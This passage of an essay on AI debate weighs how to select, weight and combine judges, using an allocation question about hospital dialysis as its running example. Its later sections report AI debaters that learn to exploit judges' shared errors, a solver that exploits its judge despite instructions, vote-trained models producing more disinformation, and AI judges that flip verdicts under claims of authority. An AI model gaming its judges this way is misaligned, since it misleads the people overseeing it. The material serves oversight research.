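| Moral dilemmas, 2026 | 5% aged 65 or over | All had a degree | 59% British or American |

The first two rows come from Chalkidis and are old, but newer figures are scarce. Chalkidis found no further information about annotators in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, and Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say only that outside platforms recruit and manage the workers. In the newest project in the table, only three of the 61 evaluators were 65 or older, an age group that includes many dialysis patients.

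Some developers work harder to balance their pool of judges. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected judgments of AI responses from 3,603 trained, paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers then assembled subsets of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They avoid calling these subsets representative, because a separate survey they ran with 15,000 people also matched each country's population on education and region. The dialysis network needs a different kind of balance, because even a perfect national sample of 100 adults would probably not include anyone on dialysis.

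Even people who get to judge may have little effect on the result. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's 1,000 participants write and rate criteria for good answers to contested questions. Questions averaged about 15 criteria each. The researchers then made a short version with at most four per question, keeping criteria that had high ratings and did not conflict. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short version drops the criterion that the answer should include relevant Islamic context.

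### Superjudges

Developers have a good reason to filter judges, because bad ones may do more harm in a debate than elsewhere. Debate can strengthen a judge's biases as well as correct them, so Irving and Askell suspect that it makes answers worse when judges fall below some threshold of ability. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they propose research on how to find, train or assemble "superjudges" who are reliably above that threshold.

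The name comes from *superforecasters*, amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed accurate for years by using particular methods, which improved with practice, and they did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable a year or two later.

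Forecasters are easy to score because their predictions can be checked against what happens. For judges, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. They warn that any such filter needs careful scrutiny because it could bias the choice of judges. They also distinguish skill at judging arguments from knowledge of the subject, since experts on politics may forecast worse than non-experts.

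In the dialysis case, comparing applicants' verdicts with each other's or with kidney doctors' could go wrong. If nearly all the applicants are healthy, a former patient who notices something the others missed will disagree with them and score badly. Kidney doctors know more than the applicants, but a test based on the doctors' verdicts would also reward applicants for sharing the doctors' priorities. A safer test compares each applicant's quick verdict with the verdict they reach after a week of study. This measures how easily a debate misleads someone without requiring them to agree with anyone else.

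Even a filter that looks neutral can change the answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They checked whether each person gave similar scores to similar requests. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

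The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency. A developer who compared the group's mix of ages and political views before and after filtering would therefore probably miss the change.

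The consistent raters may have seen dangers the others missed. But part of the pattern could be mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency, not skill at judging debates, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

Skill at judging arguments can correlate with particular values for several reasons. Sometimes the answer key of the test used to measure that skill favors those values. Even with a fair test, schooling could produce the same correlation, because people with more education may be better at spotting fallacies and may also have different views about age and merit.

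Better reasoning might also change people's values. Someone who learns to recognize bad arguments may give up an opinion that depended on one. The filter would then select people who are already closer to their own idealized values, and the others might move closer to theirs with the same practice. The network could test this by training the applicants who failed, which would also keep them in the pool, and then asking them about dialysis again. If they learn to spot fallacies but still care as much about equal chances, their view did not come from poor reasoning, and excluding them would have changed the result for no good reason.

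A moderate link between skill and values can reverse a majority. Suppose the network narrows the dialysis question to two options. Option A puts most weight on equal chances and option B on expected years of life. On reflection, 60 percent of stakeholders would favor A. Among 1,000 applicants with the same views as the stakeholders, 600 favor A and 400 favor B. If 30 percent of A's supporters and 55 percent of B's pass the test, the network ends up with 180 supporters of A and 220 of B, and A's share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

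### More judges from the wrong pool

The network might hope to fix this by hiring more judges. Assume that each judge votes as they would on reflection, that the network draws judges at random and independently, and that the majority wins. If a share $p$ of the pool favors A and there is an odd number $n$ of judges, the probability that A wins is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

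The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of the judges choose A.

| Number of judges | Drawn from stakeholders (60% favor A) | Drawn from the hired pool (45% favor A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

A larger panel is much more likely to choose A, the option most stakeholders would favor, if its judges are drawn from the stakeholders, but less likely if they come from the hired pool. One hired judge would choose A almost half the time, while a panel of 1,001 hired judges would choose it less than once in a thousand tries.

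Hiring more judges reduces *sampling error*, the chance difference between a panel and its pool. In a panel of 101, A's share will typically be within about five percentage points of its share in the pool. But drawing more judges doesn't change the 15-point difference between the pool and the stakeholders.

Larger panels would also look more reliable to a developer who repeated the exercise to check its results. Two single judges from the hired pool would agree about half the time, and two panels of 101 would agree almost three-quarters of the time. But the larger panels would more often choose the option most stakeholders reject.

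AI models could be an even narrower pool. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from 21 models with the preferences of people in their five-country survey, scoring both on how far they favored secular over traditional values, and self-expression over economic and physical security. People in every country varied widely. The models' English answers almost all fell on the secular and self-expressive side, where they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The study did not test how the models would judge a debate. Still, a network that used models from several companies could not assume that they had different outlooks.

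### Choosing judges differently

The simplest remedy is to draw judges at random from the stakeholders. The network has a list of its patients and staff and could ask patients to name relatives. But many of the sickest patients would decline, so the network might also need *quotas*, which reserve seats for particular groups.

Suppose half of the stakeholders are over 60. If 80 percent of the older half and 40 percent of the younger half favor A, its overall support is 60 percent. If only one in eight volunteers is over 60, A's share among them falls to 45 percent. Reserving half of the seats for people over 60 brings it back to 60 percent, but only if the older volunteers think like other people their age. Older people who are well enough to volunteer may care less about equal chances than others their age do. If only 60 percent of the older volunteers favor A, the quota brings A's share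 to 50 percent.

Courts face similar difficulties when they choose juries. American courts draw names at random from a master list and question the people they summon. Each side can then strike some of them without giving a reason. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that minority groups are underrepresented even before the lawyers strike anyone. It also cites Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, who found that prosecutors disproportionately struck younger people and defense lawyers older ones.

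*Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) shows how letting each side strike potential jurors can eliminate a minority. Suppose a jury of ten must be drawn from a panel of 100 people, 70 blue and 30 red, and one side prefers blue jurors while the other prefers red. If each side has 45 strikes, the side that prefers blue can remove all 30 red people. Letting each side pick five jurors instead can overrepresent the minority, because the side that prefers red can pick five red people, giving 30 percent of the panel half the jury.

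Takatsuji's solution is to mix picks and strikes. Let $a$ be the number of jurors one side has picked so far, and $b$ the number of people the other side has struck. With a panel of 100 and a jury of ten, the method works if, at every step and for both sides,

$$9a - 10 < b < 9a + 10.$$

One side's strikes therefore have to keep pace with the other's picks, at about nine strikes for each pick. Neither side can remove a group before the other can pick from it, or fill the jury with its favorites before the other can strike them. The first side can then guarantee at least seven blue jurors and the second at least three red ones.

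Cohen and colleagues propose a method closer to dividing a cake, in which one side sorts the candidates into groups and the other picks one person from each group. For example, nine candidates for three seats might be ranked from 1, who cares least about expected years of life, to 9, who cares most. The network wants high numbers and the patients' association wants low ones. If the network has to leave one person out and sort the rest into groups of two, three and three, it expects the association to pick the lowest number in each group. Its best choice is therefore to leave out 1 and group 8 with 9, 5 with 6 and 7, and 2 with 3 and 4. The association picks 8, 5 and 2, the middle members of the top, middle and bottom thirds. The same three people get the seats if the association makes the groups and the network picks.

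Cohen and colleagues prove that their method gives a more representative small sample than random selection, which could by bad luck pick candidates 7, 8 and 9. But the method requires both sides to know how the candidates rank. An AI debate already has two opposing sides, so the debaters could choose the judges themselves, though they would then have to know the judges' leanings and could tailor their arguments accordingly.

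These methods make a jury resemble its panel, but the panel may not resemble the stakeholders. If the panel is the hired pool, in which 45 percent favor A, Takatsuji's method guarantees A's supporters only four of ten seats.

With *jury learning*, the developer has to state who the judges are meant to represent. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used ratings of how toxic online comments were to train a model that predicts how each rater would score a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their scores and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

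The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries for this task. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and their juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction.

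If the hospital network had to announce a jury of six patients, three relatives and three staff members, patients could object that staff had too many seats. With the contractor, there is no such announcement. But the network would still choose the numbers, and Gordon and colleagues say their method is progress when a well-intentioned person uses it. The method also can't seat anyone who isn't in the data. If no dialysis patient has rated anything, the system can't put one on the jury, even if the user asks for six patients.

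### Those who cannot judge

Some stakeholders couldn't judge a debate even if invited. A four-year-old on dialysis can't weigh survival statistics, and a person who will need treatment in thirty years may not have been born yet. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls the question of whose views should count *standing*, a term he adapts from the right to bring a case to court. He argues that designers must settle this question at the start rather than leave it to the people they consult, because someone must first decide whom to consult. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

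One common answer is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Baum appeals to a similar idea when he explains why designers might consult society instead of imposing their own ethics. The principle would clearly include the four-year-old. It might also include the contractor, who is healthy now but could need dialysis someday. If a small chance of being affected is enough, almost everyone is a stakeholder, so the network would have to decide whether people with more at stake should have more say.

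Who is affected also depends on the options. A choice between A and B mostly affects patients. If the network could also close a maternity ward to buy more machines, expectant mothers would become stakeholders too. The network therefore has to decide which options the debate covers before it can apply the principle.

Baum thinks leaving out children may not matter much if their parents have a say, but he worries more about future generations. People generally care less about the distant future, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now. He also discusses farm animals, which robots already manage in some places. If robots learn their values only from humans, they could continue or even worsen the animals' mistreatment. Adrià Moret went further in 2023 and proposed that coherent extrapolated volition should cover all sentient beings. He thinks the reasons for consulting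 all of humanity, and not just an AI system's developers, also support including other beings with interests.

If animals have standing, judges have to take their interests into account whether or not they care about animals. Relying on a judge who cares about animals would make their interests count only as much as that judge happened to care, and the next judge might not care at all.

Someone still has to work out what those interests are. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, in which an available being describes what an unavailable one would want. A pig farmer, a vet and an animal welfare campaigner might describe a pig's wishes very differently, so the choice of proxy could decide the debate. Idealized values don't help much, because it's unclear what a pig would want with full information about farming, or whether the question makes sense. A judge could more reasonably ask what causes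 the pig pain and what it tries to get or avoid, much as surrogates decide by a patient's best interests when they can't tell what the patient would have wanted.

The four-year-old's idealized values might be those she would hold as a well-informed adult, but these depend partly on how she grows up, including whether she spends her childhood on dialysis. The values of people who don't exist yet depend even more on what others do now.

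Giving standing to more beings can also create new ways to manipulate the result. Baum points out that AI systems with standing could outvote everyone else because they are easy to copy. Baum also warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could change who makes up a society to change the values an AI system learns from it. On a much smaller scale, a network that consulted only the current waiting list could influence the verdict by deciding whom to put on the list.

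### Accuracy and authority

A judge could predict the patients' considered answer correctly every time and still have no authority to decide for them. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes several meanings of representation. A representative may receive authority in advance, as an elected official does, or may have to answer to people afterward. Someone can also represent a group by resembling its members, or by acting in their interests and responding to their wishes. A contractor who reports 35 gives the answer the patients would support, but the patients did not appoint the contractor and have no way to object if the next answer is wrong.

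Random selection and quotas aim to choose judges who resemble the people they represent. Pitkin thought resemblance was not enough, because people can be held accountable for what they do but not for what they are like. A patient chosen by lottery resembles the other patients but doesn't owe them an explanation unless the rules require one. If the patients had first voted to use a lottery, they would at least have authorized the procedure.

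OpenAI's survey is an example of how a model can reflect people's judgments accurately without giving those people authority over the decision. A model that ranked responses according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff reviewed possible changes, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others. The company acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants. They were consulted but had no power to decide, and they would have had none even if the model had agreed with them every time.

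LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes an AI system's shareholders, such as the company that builds it, from the stakeholders it affects. For example, the communities most affected by crime-prediction software have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment requires ongoing institutions through which affected communities can contest decisions. The hospital network could let patients appeal the allocation rule and require a new debate when an appeal succeeds.

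Accountability is harder to arrange when the judge is an AI model. Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that nobody can hold an AI system morally responsible, partly because it lacks the necessary control over its actions. Dai would treat its behavior as the outcome of a political process among people, who can be asked whether the process was legitimate as well as whether the outcome was correct. The network would then have to explain why it chose that model instead of just saying that the model had decided.

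Defenders of expert judges can reply that people often accept authority they never voted for. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following it would help people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A patient doesn't need to have elected a doctor to take the dose the doctor prescribes. Similarly, a judge who has studied the survival data and spent months talking to patients might be justified in deciding for people who are too ill to follow a long debate.

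David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself entitle someone to be in charge. His objection is especially strong when people disagree about who knows better. Baum makes the related point that testing whether crowds give better answers than individuals requires a standard for better answers that doesn't come from the crowd. Testing experts on how much years of life should count likewise requires a standard that doesn't come from the experts, whereas the network can check an expert's survival estimates against what happens to patients.

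Patients can also authorize an expert themselves. If the patients' association chose the contractor from a list of trained judges, and could read the contractor's reasons and replace the contractor, the contractor would no longer be a proxy judge. Animals and people who don't exist yet can't do any of this, so someone else has to choose their judge. A developer could appoint a separate advocate who could challenge the verdict on their behalf.

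## What a panel of judges measures

Suppose the hospital network replaces the contractor with a panel of nine judges and makes them as different as possible. It might want variety for two reasons, and each reason calls for a different panel.

One reason to use a panel of judges is to cancel out individual mistakes. A judge who is easily impressed by medical jargon could sit with a nurse who sees through it and a retired accountant who checks the arithmetic. They could correct one another even if all three had the same values. The other reason is to include different values, so that people who care most about equal chances vote alongside people who care most about years of life. A panel like that can still share a mistake. For example, nine patients of different ages and outlooks may all have read the same leaflet that gives the wrong survival figure.

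When judges answer with a number, a panel's average verdict is

$$\bar v = \bar v^* + b + \bar e,$$

where $\bar v^*$ is the average of the judges' idealized verdicts, $b$ is any error they all share, and $\bar e$ is the average of the errors peculiar to each judge. Suppose the network hires only contractors, who would all settle on 60 under ideal conditions. A debater's jargon pushes every one of them up by 6 points, and each is also off by about 15 points in one direction or the other. With nine judges, the individual errors typically move the average by 5 points, and with a hundred judges by 1.5. The larger panel therefore ends up close to 66. It has averaged out the individual errors but not the effect of the jargon, and no number of contractors will bring it to the stakeholders' 35.

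### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His *jury theorem* concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each judge has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and $p$ is greater than one half. The judges also vote independently, so learning that one of them is wrong tells us nothing about the others. The majority's chance of being right then follows from the formula that gave option A's chances among the hired judges, with $p$ now standing for a judge's chance of being right instead of A's share of the pool. For three judges it comes to

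$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which adds the chance that all three are right to the chance that exactly two are. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 78 percent of the time and a panel of eleven 92 percent. As the panel grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, three judges are right 35 percent of the time and eleven only 25 percent, and a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong.

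All of these assumptions are doubtful in a debate on ethics. The question may not have a single correct answer. Skilled debaters may find arguments that make most judges less accurate than chance. Judges who read the same transcript are also not fully independent. If both debaters leave out a fact that would change the answer, every judge will probably miss it.

### What remains when values differ

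UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision of AI, openly makes the first assumption, that an AI system's outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if it isn't obvious at the time. It then asks whether developers could improve training by pooling several people's ratings, giving confident raters more weight, or letting raters talk before they decide. These are natural questions about computer code, which either works or doesn't. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues' *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with two organizers from the same institute, describes human values as varying greatly between people and cultures and changing over time. If so, the dialysis question may have no true answer for a panel to find.

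Condorcet's arithmetic still applies when there is no correct answer, but a large panel then measures the majority view in the pool it was drawn from, as it did with the hired judges. Even when the panel is drawn fairly, its verdict can hide a close division. If 51 percent of stakeholders favor option A on reflection, a random panel of 10,001 stakeholders who vote according to their reflective views will choose A about 98 percent of the time, although almost half of all stakeholders would reject it.

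Moral questions might have correct answers that judges are better than chance at finding, in which case the theorem would apply to ethics as well as to arithmetic. But without an answer key, nobody can check that $p$ is above one half. A panel of a thousand American men in 1820 would very likely have voted against letting women vote, and so would a second panel of a thousand.

The theorem is more useful if the network asks what the patients would endorse on reflection, because judges who disagree about fairness can then pool their estimates of a single answer. But the judges still need to make different mistakes. If nine healthy contractors each assume that patients think as they do, they will all make the same mistake. Judges with different values would project different opinions onto the patients, and some of those errors would cancel. Having different values on the panel can therefore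 help even when the only aim is accuracy.

### Three human judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues tested panels in AI debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one. Someone who falsely believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, will probably also be wrong about American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s.

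In the basic experiment, 92 people each judged one debate alone. About 21 percent switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 percent switched the other way. In a separate experiment with a single AI advisor, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers formed the panels afterward, by sorting people from three of the experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then combined each group's individual votes, either counting them equally or giving more weight to judges who had reported more confidence.

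| Who decides | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three judges, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains were statistically significant. The gain of almost 20 points between the last two rows shows how much debate helped groups that voted, not how much voting helped. Individually, the 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points. Their majority verdicts improved by 19.4 points, almost exactly what Condorcet's formula predicts, though with only 72 groups such a close match must be partly luck. When $p$ is close to one half, each point of individual accuracy gained adds about a point and a half to the accuracy of a majority of three, and each point lost subtracts about as much.

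The advantage of three judges over one is less certain. With 72 groups, sampling error alone could shift the 65.3 percent figure by about ten points in either direction, a range that includes the single judge's 57.6 percent. Weighting by confidence gave a correct verdict in only two more groups than an equal vote did. The groups' starting beliefs mattered far more. When most members began with the correct general belief, confidence-weighted verdicts were right 86.1 percent of the time after the debate. When most began with the false one, accuracy rose from 19.4 percent but reached only 44.4 percent.

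Human judges who rated their confidence at 75 or higher after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the judges in that analysis. On an ethical question, though, confidence may come from strong feeling or from being used to having one's opinion count. Weighting by confidence would give a patient who says "about 30, I suppose" less influence than a contractor who is certain of 70, even if she would hold her view just as firmly after years of reflection.

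### Why similar judges add little

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measures how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Each model compared pairs of answers to an instruction, voting several times on each pair. The paper estimates the correlation between the votes' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes are always wrong together. On a test designed to mislead judges, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and about 0.7 for the MiniMax family.

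With correlations this high, extra votes barely change accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five. Five independent votes of that quality would have been right only 43 percent of the time, since each vote was worse than chance. Correlation therefore prevented the drop in accuracy that the theorem predicts for this judge, but it also removes most of the gain for better judges.

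*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula that explains why. Suppose $K$ judges each err with probability $\varepsilon$, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of a panel's error is then proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With independent judges, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks in proportion to the size of the panel. If we ask how many independent judges would produce the same variance as $K$ correlated ones, the answer is

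$$m = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 7 judges are worth | 101 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 101.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

$m$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges the network adds. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of judges is worth no more than five independent ones. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, an online essay, compares this to a company that thinks it has 30 employees but has "three, rehired ten times".

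Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also fell short of what independent errors would predict. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three models barely beat the best single model (89.61 percent accuracy against 89.55 percent), because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. People with similar schooling who were recruited from one site may share mistakes too, though probably fewer.

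These correlations can be calculated only because the tests have answer keys. The dialysis question has none, so if nine judges all say 60, the network can tell that they agree but not whether they share a mistake or a value.

### Debaters who look for shared mistakes

Test questions stay the same whoever the judges are, but trained debaters can choose arguments that exploit a panel's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this danger. It also predicts that if most jurors share a bias, voting will preserve it and adding jurors won't help.

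Recursive debates break a large question into smaller ones. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why debaters can exploit this. Suppose people misjudge only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet. The debaters influence which smaller questions reach the judge, and after training they may steer the debate until most of those questions come from that 1 percent. The judge could then be wrong often despite a low error rate on ordinary questions. In the dialysis debate, the contractors might understand most statistics but treat an average survival time as a forecast for each patient. A debater who discovered this would bring every argument back to averages.

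A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges each misjudge 5 percent of questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent if they all misjudge the same questions. But a debater who can search for the questions in that 0.7 percent may still find them, so it also matters whether any argument available to the debaters would fool most of the panel. Carro and colleagues did not test this, because they assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend.

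In Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language, but the solver still learned to exploit the judge. Having the same judge vote again would probably have done little, since text that fools a model once will often fool it again. People also share weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues tried rhetorical tricks on human judges, verdicts shifted toward whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

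The UK AISI post also suggests letting one debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers, say 1 percent. The other debater can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong about any 1 percent of the answers. This doesn't require knowing where the judge's mistakes are, but someone has to choose the percentage. When a reader asked how to do this without a source of true answers, the author suggested comparing the judge with larger and more expert teams, or raising the percentage until the system stopped being useful. On the dialysis question, a debater could also overrule judgments that aren't mistakes. If only a few of the smaller questions reveal how much patients care about equal chances, overruling those few would remove the patients' values from the debate.

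### Discussion and conformity

Judges who talk before voting might notice one another's mistakes, but they also stop being independent. Carro and colleagues had human judges read a debate, give a verdict, and then discuss it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person chatted with two AI judges. Human accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be due to chance.

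The researchers also ran panels of three and seven AI judges. Because the models had already learned many of the facts, the researchers instructed some judges to start from the true general belief and others from the false one, and one group always outnumbered the other by one. Uniform panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew on five models and gave each judge a persona with traits such as religion, race and gender.

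| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, uniform | 50.5% | 50.0% | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 judges, uniform | 50.9% | 48.1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, diverse | 59.5% | 63.1% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, diverse | 58.3% | 64.3% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Only the diverse panels of seven improved by a statistically significant amount, and half of that improvement made up for accuracy they had lost while reading the debate. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve any kind of panel, including uniform panels that voted without discussion.

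In uniform panels of three, 25.1 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, 53.8 percent of minority judges gave way. In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though they were more confident on average. That difference in how often they gave way could be due to chance, but the contrast with diverse panels was clear in panels of seven.

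Requiring consensus lowered the uniform panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Panels failed to agree in 4.1 percent of cases, and the scoring counted those cases as wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

It's hard to say what made the diverse panels better. They varied in both model and persona, so either could have been responsible. They were also about ten points more accurate before the debate began, perhaps because some models resisted the instruction to believe something false. The discussion may have helped simply because a judge on the panel knew the answer. The study did not test voting in diverse panels. All the questions were factual, and no subject expert had checked the statements.

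On a factual question, Condorcet's reasoning gives a lone judge some reason to reconsider if two careful colleagues have independently reached the opposite answer. On a question of values, their votes are evidence that the judge is wrong only if all of them are looking for the same answer. A patient who gives up 35 because eight contractors prefer 60 may be too modest or tired of arguing, and in either case the panel loses the view the network invited her to contribute.

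### How to read a unanimous verdict

Suppose all nine dialysis judges settle on 60 after an afternoon of discussion. They may have heard good reasons for it, or a few may have gone along with the rest. Or they may have agreed from the start because the network recruited similar people. The final vote looks the same in each case, so the network needs records from before the final vote to tell these cases apart.

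Each judge could give a private verdict before reading the debate, another after reading it but before meeting the other judges, and a third a week after the discussion. Comparing the last two with the panel's joint verdict would distinguish between some of the possibilities.

| Private verdicts before discussion | Verdict announced together | Private verdicts a week later | Most natural interpretation |
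|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 63 | 60 | 57 to 63 | The judges were alike from the start |
| 30 to 75 | 60 | 30 to 75 | Some went along in the room and never changed their minds |
| 30 to 75 | 60 | 57 to 63 | Reasons persuaded them, or conformity lasted |

The first row may reflect a pool of similar judges, or a debate that led very different judges to the same view. The verdicts from before the debate would help to distinguish these explanations, as would a second panel recruited elsewhere.

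The third row is ambiguous because people can sincerely adopt an opinion that they first accepted under pressure. Asking for reasons helps a little. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that AI judges often reversed their verdicts when challenged with claims of authority, and that their new justifications often had little in common with the old ones. The study treats the new justifications as a sign of rationalization, but a judge who had learned something important should also give a new reason. It would be better evidence of learning if the judge could name the fact or argument that changed the verdict, and if it also persuaded people who weren't part of the discussion.

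The network could test that by collecting the best arguments from the discussion and giving them, without names or vote counts, to similar people who read them alone. It should include the same number from each side, because a majority produces more arguments by having more members. If patients who read alone also move from 35 toward 60, the arguments probably caused the shift. If they stay near 35, the patients on the panel were probably influenced by the other panelists' presence.

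Carro and colleagues' design suggests another check that doesn't need an answer key. For each debate, they built two panels that differed only in one judge's starting belief, which was enough to reverse the majority. With people, the network could randomly assign patients to panels that mostly lean high or mostly lean low. If patients who start at 35 finish near 60 on one kind of panel and stay at 35 on the other, then the other panel members affected their verdicts.

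With AI judges, the network should also keep every reply in full. Yang and colleagues had pairs of models discuss their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last. But when their software couldn't read a model's first reply, it recorded a vote for the first answer by default. Because they had not saved the replies, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from judges whose first recorded vote was only the default.

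## Combining the verdicts of judges who still disagree

Suppose the hospital network now draws its judges from a pool of 55 contractors and 45 patients, all of whom have full information and have had enough time to reflect. The contractors have settled on 60 and the patients on 35, and no further argument would move either group. Convergence has failed even though no judge is making a mistake that a better debate could correct, and the network still needs one number.

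An *aggregation rule* turns several people's verdicts into one. A network uses such a rule even if nobody chose it, because any method of turning verdicts into rewards settles disagreements in some particular way.

### What debaters learn from a mixed pool

Google DeepMind's researchers rewarded each side of a debate with its share of the votes. If the network did the same with judges drawn at random from this pool, a debater defending 60 would win 55 percent of the votes on average against either 35 or 50, because the contractors would prefer 60 in both cases. Both debaters would therefore learn in training to defend 60.

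More generally, when the options lie on a line and every judge prefers the number closer to their own, the median judge's number beats every other option. So a pool of 55 contractors and 45 patients gives the same answer as a pool of 100 contractors. But if the network replaced six contractors with patients, the answer would drop to 35.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models with a similar incentive. Each model wrote pairs of campaign messages for real political candidates. Twenty simulated voters, all played by one AI model with different personas, chose between the messages, and the researchers trained the writer on whichever message most voters preferred. A message that won 11 to 9 counted as much as one that won 20 to 0. Against their untrained versions, the trained models won between 52.4 and 54.9 percent of the votes. The share of messages containing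 disinformation rose from 5.7 to about 7 percent for one model and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for the other, and both models also used more populist rhetoric.

No opponent answered these messages. A good debater might have exposed the false claims, but fact-checking alone can't refute an appeal to the majority's interests.

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

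| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three head-to-head majorities. C wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

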